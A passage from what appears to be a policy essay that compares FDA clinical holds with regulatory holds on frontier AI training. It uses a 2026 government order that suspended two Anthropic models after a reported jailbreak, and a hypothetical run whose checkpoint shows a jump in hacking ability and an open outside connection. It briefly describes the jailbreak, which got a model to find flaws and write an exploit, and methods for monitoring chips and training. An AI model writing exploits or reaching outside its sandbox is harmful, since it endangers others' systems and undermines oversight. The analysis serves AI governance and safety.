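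Verification would depend mainly on chips. Countries would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a site that inspectors could monitor. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 16-chip cluster, the largest that could go unregistered, does about 5.5 × 10²⁰ a day and would need five years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴. A hundred such clusters working together could reach it in 18 days if slow connections between them caused no delay, so inspectors would also need to trace chips from the factory and look for large numbers of missing chips.

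Better training methods would weaken any fixed limit by getting more capability out of the same number of operations. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, but compliance with that ban is much harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find out what a few dozen researchers were working on.

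AI Futures Project would let countries keep using their data centres to run existing models. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. Inspectors could therefore distinguish training from running models by putting monitoring devices on the network cables. Alternatively, governments could refit data centres so that their chips exchange data too slowly for a large training run. Engineers still have to develop versions of this equipment that could withstand tampering by a government. Without them, the group warns, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily to satisfy the other.

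An agreement puts the nearest rivals under the same hold, so g in the delay formula becomes the gap to the nearest secret project or non-member country. AI Futures Project thinks this could gain years and perhaps decades. Under the agreement, though, countries would keep accumulating chips that they weren't using for research. If it collapsed, they could all restart at once with far more computing power than before, and progress might be faster than if nobody had stopped. The group's plan for an international deal includes a way for the two sides to destroy each other's computing power if the deal fails.

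In his December post, Amodei described an outcome that looks more likely: regulation in democracies, measures to slow China down, some restraint by China for its own political reasons, and limited agreements on matters such as incident hotlines and the worst military uses of AI. The White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China in September. A hotline would not stop any training, but it could carry warnings that lead a regulator to act. The hold of January 2003 began when French researchers told FDA about a sick child, and a warning from a Chinese laboratory about an escaped model could give an American regulator the same kind of reason to act.

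## Which features of a hold still work for AI training

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier AI models offline with about 90 minutes' notice. The order took effect as quickly as a clinical hold but lacked most of FDA's other procedures, so it shows what those procedures are for. It restricted who could use the models but did not restrict training.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

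Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States.

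*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an account of the episode by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the deadline at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. The episode was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

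The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw.

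The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, officials considered it grave and asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

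Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that issues export licences, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that no other department had reviewed it, and that Kessler said none had to.

The order ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also blocked more harmless requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards, and Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases,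 and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the order if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but set no specific criteria for doing so.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval a bad model for AI but thought this process was worse. FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress defined, and companies can challenge its decisions. In June, nobody outside the negotiations knew what had made the models too dangerous to use, or what then made them safe enough. Cato also argued that the White House had in effect created a licensing system, because other companies would expect retaliation if they skipped the government's voluntary tests.

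Cato is right about the standards and the lack of an appeal, but it overstates FDA's openness, since FDA sends its reasons for a hold to the sponsor and not to the public. The order also lasted only 18 days, much less than most clinical holds. It ended that quickly largely because Anthropic is an important company. A small developer with the same problem might have found nobody to negotiate with.

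### Starting a run and stopping it

A drug trial may begin 30 days after the sponsor files its IND unless the FDA objects. This automatic start would suit AI training with some changes. Developers plan a frontier run months ahead, so a 30-day wait could overlap with their preparations and cause little delay. The automatic start also protects developers from being held up indefinitely by a regulator that doesn't respond.

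The arrangement needs a filing to start the review period and enough staff to read it before the period ends. US law does not require such a filing. CAISI has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million since 2024, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). If an office that small fell behind, training runs would begin before anyone had examined them. The automatic permission should also be narrower than FDA's. It could cover training only up to the abilities the developer forecast in its filing, and a model that exceeded the forecast would need a new decision.

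FDA can order a hold by telephone, and that feature carries over to AI training almost unchanged. When FDA wrote its hold procedures into regulation in 1987, one commenter wanted sponsors to get 48 hours' notice of a safety hold, and another wanted holds on other grounds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted every appeal. FDA rejected both ideas, explaining that its reviewers had little time to decide whether a study should start and that a sponsor could later change the study substantially without advance notice. FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004) similarly justifies using holds against dishonest or careless investigators on the ground that the agency's other penalties might come too late for the people in the trial.

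Both reasons apply at least as well to AI. Engineers change a training run more often than doctors change a trial. They can also save a checkpoint and stop within minutes, without interrupting a patient's treatment. The June order showed that a company can switch off even a widely used product in an evening.

A quick order is fair only if the caller says what must stop and why. FDA's rule requires a brief statement of both. Goodwin's *Clinical Holds* (2020), a law firm's advice to drug companies, warns that the full list of reasons may take another 30 days to arrive and that the company should learn as much as it can from the first call.

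FDA's listed grounds for a hold carry over with changes. An AI regulator would need at least four: an unreasonable risk to people outside the company, too little information to judge that risk, a misleading filing, and security too weak to protect the weights. FDA's ground about unqualified investigators could become one about unqualified security or testing staff. FDA can also stop a late-phase trial whose design could never produce useful evidence, because it would put patients at risk for nothing. That ground should not carry over, because a badly designed training run mostly produces a disappointing model, which the developer already has good reason to avoid.

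The June order is an example of an agency acting without a suitable ground. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce's letter did not identify any military intelligence use. Commerce had also told companies for years that using software remotely does not count as exporting it.

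A good list of grounds would also specify how serious a problem must be to justify a hold. FDA wrote that a study's design must be "clearly deficient" so that its reviewers would not impose holds over trivial or easily corrected faults. The AI industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. The scale is a sensible start, but a regulator should not let the companies it oversees decide what score justifies a hold.

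### What the order covers

FDA can stop one trial, or part of one, and let the rest continue. In 1987 a commenter worried that FDA might halt a study with six investigators because one of them was unqualified. FDA answered that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part, and it changed its rule so that its first call about a hold must name the studies affected.

A hold can also cover a closely related product. BioWorld reported in January 2026 that FDA had held two Regenxbio gene therapies after a tumour appeared in one participant. An AI regulator would need the same power over fine-tuned or distilled versions of a held model.

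Partial scope carries over **with changes**, because a developer can move chips and copy weights in ways that have no equivalent for hospital patients. The order also has to draw a distinction that the developer can enforce. The June order let Americans go on using both models, but it was total in practice because Anthropic had no way to tell who was American. A regulator should ask the developer which users, computers and copies it can separate before drafting the order or, in an emergency, settle the scope within a day or two of the stop.

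Rasser proposes a ladder of remedies for security problems in released models. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. If a model gave attackers moderate help, the developer would have to limit access and keep better records. If people could get past the safeguards on a high-risk ability, temporary restrictions would follow. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. Commerce used a remedy close to the top of this ladder for a problem that, if Anthropic's tests are right, belonged near the bottom.

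FDA may let patients who need to stay on a drug continue taking it during a hold if the likely benefit outweighs the risk, according to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024). Some holds mainly protect recruitment or drug supplies for a better-designed trial, and Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) states that these ordinarily stop only new enrollment. FDA can also add an exception later. *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* describes how FDA put TKM-Ebola, an experimental drug, on hold in July 2014 after healthy volunteers showed raised levels of inflammatory molecules. In August, during the West African epidemic, FDA eased this to a partial hold that made it possible to treat people with Ebola, who were likely enough to die that a risk too high for healthy volunteers could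 be acceptable.

The exception carries over to AI **with changes**, since two groups might need it. The first is existing users. A hold on an unreleased model takes nothing from them, but a hold on a released model that is still being trained could. Losing a model rarely endangers anyone's life, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout June, but the loss can still do serious damage. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, told a court that losing Fable 5 was threatening its survival as a business. Organisations that use a model to defend hospitals, power grids or banks have the strongest claim to an exception, and Commerce did restore Mythos 5 first to American organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure.

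The second group is the researchers who have to fix the problem. Rozenshtein warned in June that export controls might keep some of them away from the model that worried the government. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5. A training hold should exempt safety work from the start, provided it is done in an isolated environment.

Safety research is hard to distinguish from work on capabilities. For a general slowdown, AI Futures Project suggests that companies publish the code and results of any safety research the rules allow. A company that secretly used this research to work on capabilities would then pay for the computing and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would begin by allowing the research about 5 percent of a company's computing power, and raise the share to perhaps 25 percent if the system worked. It would let auditors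 approve exceptions to publication. A hold over hacking ability would need these exceptions because the research could describe working attacks.

### Reasons, answers and appeals

FDA's duty to explain a hold in writing carries over **with changes**, chiefly a much shorter deadline. FDA first proposed a 15-day deadline for itself, then decided it needed 30 days. Its letters must describe the reasons for the hold in detail and keep them separate from other comments on the trial, so that the sponsor knows exactly what it must fix. Anthropic had no such list of reasons, so it worked out which report had probably led to the order and responded to that report.

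The sponsor's burden of answering a hold letter carries over to AI developers, because only the developer has full access to the model, the training records and the engineers who understand them. FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision* says the agency uses a hold when it believes a trial would be unreasonably risky or "cannot confirm" otherwise, and the sponsor must then address the issue.

Rasser would put the burden on the government instead. A restriction would lapse unless an independent body confirmed the danger and the agency issued a written finding. This would have helped Anthropic in June, when the accusation came from another company and the government never published any evidence. But it would be a poor rule for a hold over missing information, because the developer could end the hold by withholding the information. It would be better for the regulator to check an outsider's claim before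 relying on it, and for the developer to answer once the claim holds up. FDA similarly requires credible evidence before it stops a trial over an investigator's misconduct.

The deadline for the regulator's reply also needs changes, because FDA's 30-day limit is less strict than it sounds. The clock starts only when FDA has what it considers a complete response, and FDA can take up to 30 days to tell the sponsor that something is missing. If FDA misses the deadline, it telephones the sponsor to discuss progress, and the trial stays on hold. When Congress wrote the deadline into law, FDA aimed to meet it for 75 percent of responses in the first year and 90 percent in the next four.

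Under Rasser's plan, the order would end if the agency missed its deadline. That puts pressure on the agency, but it might also let training of a dangerous model resume because an official was ill or a developer had sent 10,000 pages of test results. FDA's rule, by contrast, can leave a company waiting indefinitely. An AI law could keep the run stopped and automatically send an overdue case to a judge or a more senior official, who would have a few days to decide.

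Appeals also carry over **with changes**. FDA once had a formal appeals process for disputes over drug applications but abandoned it after just over a year because it was too complicated for small disagreements and too rigid for large scientific ones. FDA replaced it with an ombudsman for procedural complaints, informal talks about the science, and outside advisers where they could help. Sponsors can also go to court, though Vanda waited almost a year for a ruling. At that pace, most disputed training runs would be out of date before a judge decided. An AI developer would need a technical panel that could hear its case within a week or two, with the courts available afterwards.

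Anthropic had much less recourse in June. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review of agency actions. Legion LegalTech sued anyway on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had no legal authority for the order. Companies can ask officials to reconsider, but a request does little good when the order contains no standard to argue about.

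### Secrecy and inactive files

FDA's confidentiality about clinical holds does not work for AI training. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a hold. In June 2021 FDA telephoned Kiromic BioPharma to put two of its programmes on hold. Two weeks later the company raised $40 million from investors without mentioning the holds, according to Business Law Today's *Reconciling FDA ‘Radical Transparency’ and SEC Disclosure Requirements*. Securities regulators announced a settlement with the company in December 2024.

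Keeping a hold secret does limited harm in a drug trial because the doctors and patients find out that dosing has stopped. The people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no doctor to tell them about a hold, and other developers may be running the same faulty test software. The regulator should therefore publish every training hold promptly, with its scope and grounds, but would have to leave out working attack methods and details that would help someone steal the weights. The June letter was confidential too, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later.

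Inactive status also doesn't work for AI training. FDA can move an IND to inactive status after a year on hold, partly to "clear the books" so that its staff can concentrate on trials that are still running. This is fairly harmless when the forgotten product is a drug, but a forgotten checkpoint becomes easier to run as chips improve. After a year, an AI regulator should make the developer either delete the weights or keep them in sealed storage that inspectors continue to check.

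| Feature of a clinical hold | Verdict for AI training | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic start after 30 days | With changes | Permission covers only the abilities forecast |
| Order by telephone | Carries over | None |
| Listed grounds | With changes | Risk to outsiders and weak security become grounds |
| Partial scope | With changes | Order covers copies and derived models |
| Exception for current patients | With changes | Safety researchers and critical defenders come first |
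| Written explanation | With changes | Days instead of a month |
| Sponsor must answer | Carries over | None, once the regulator has checked outside claims |
| Deadline for the reply | With changes | Overdue cases go to a judge or senior official |
| Appeal | With changes | A fast technical panel before the courts |
| Confidentiality | Fails | Publish the hold and its ground |
| Inactive status | Fails | Delete the weights or keep inspecting them |

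### A hypothetical hold on day 40

Suppose a developer plans a 120-day run on 100,000 chips. Most of the run is reinforcement learning, so the model already writes and executes code. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster does about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day and passes California's threshold of 10²⁶ on day 29. A law that counted only completed operations would apply a month too late. Here, the developer had to file before starting because its plan exceeded the threshold, and the regulator did not object within the 30 days.

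On day 40 the developer tests a scheduled checkpoint. The developer had predicted in its filing that the model would complete at most 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks by this point, but the model completes 45 percent. The monitoring system also records a connection from the test environment to an outside server. The developer reports both findings that afternoon.

An official calls the same evening and orders the run to stop. The official cites a risk to outsiders from the open connection and too little information about the jump in hacking ability. The engineers save a checkpoint and shut the run down.

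The order covers the run, the day-40 checkpoint, anything the developer makes from it, and any new run meant to produce a similar model. Older models stay in service. The developer may test the held checkpoint on 1,000 chips in a sealed environment with live monitoring, so its safety researchers can start testing that night.

The letter lists two deficiencies. The developer must show that the test environment has no route to the internet. It must also explain the jump and show that its safeguards are adequate for a model with this much hacking ability.

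Engineers find and close the open connection within four days. The other answer takes longer because they have to run the same hacking tests on checkpoints from days 10, 20 and 30. They find that the ability rose sharply only after day 30. A new batch of programming exercises had entered the training data on day 32. Two weeks after the letter, the developer submits a response offering to remove those exercises, tighten control of the weights and test the model every five days.

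The regulator's own testers try to get out of the repaired environment and fail. They accept the first answer in full. The second is plausible but unproven, since removing the exercises will not remove what the model has already learned, and there is no agreed standard for safeguards. The regulator changes the full hold to a partial one, which lets the run continue for 20 more days of training, and will decide again after testing the resulting checkpoint.

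The timetable below compares FDA's two 30-day limits with limits of 3 days for the letter and 10 for the reply. Both columns allow 14 days for the developer's response and the full limit for the regulator's letter and reply.

| Step | With FDA's limits | With shorter limits | What AI regulation still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Day 40 | Day 40 | A required forecast, and a duty to monitor training |
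| Telephone order and its scope | Day 40 | Day 40 | A legal power to stop a run, and a definition of a derived model |
| Letter | Day 70 | Day 43 | Listed grounds with levels of severity |
| Developer's response | Day 84 | Day 57 | An accepted way to show that safeguards are adequate |
| Regulator's decision | Day 114 | Day 67 | A standard for restarting, and enough expert staff |
| Total time stopped | 74 days | 27 days | |
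| Cost of idle chips | $355 million | $130 million | |

FDA's two limits are too long for this run. They would allow a 60-day stop, half the run's planned length, even if the developer answered the letter the day it arrived. If the developer took two weeks to answer and the regulator used all its time, the stop would last 74 days, which is 62 percent of this run but about 7 percent of a three-year drug trial. If the regulator rejected that first response on its last day and the developer needed another two weeks to improve it, the stop would last 118 days. A 74-day stop would use up most of a three-month lead over a competitor, whereas a 27-day stop would leave about two thirds of it.

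The shorter limits are demanding but realistic. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough for an emergency review if the agency already knows the model from earlier tests and only has to check a specific claim. In June, Anthropic and the government took 18 days to review the jailbreak, build a new classifier and test it, but that was a narrow problem with a known kind of repair. A regulator that needed to understand a surprising new ability might have to extend the hold, and the law should require the regulator to explain in writing what the extra time is for.

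At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost 100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million a day, or $288 million over 60 days. Prices vary with the chip and the contract, and the 60 days would cost $216 million at $1.50 or $432 million at $3. At any of these prices, the idle time would cost half of what the developer planned to spend on chips for the whole run.

Few developers would leave the chips idle, though. Suppose this one moved 80 percent of them to serving customers with older models, and that work was worth $1.50 per chip-hour. It would recover $2.88 million a day and still lose $1.92 million a day, or about $115 million over 60 days. With the shorter limits, the loss would be about $52 million. Income from the new model would also arrive later, and that delay could easily cost more than the loss on the chips.
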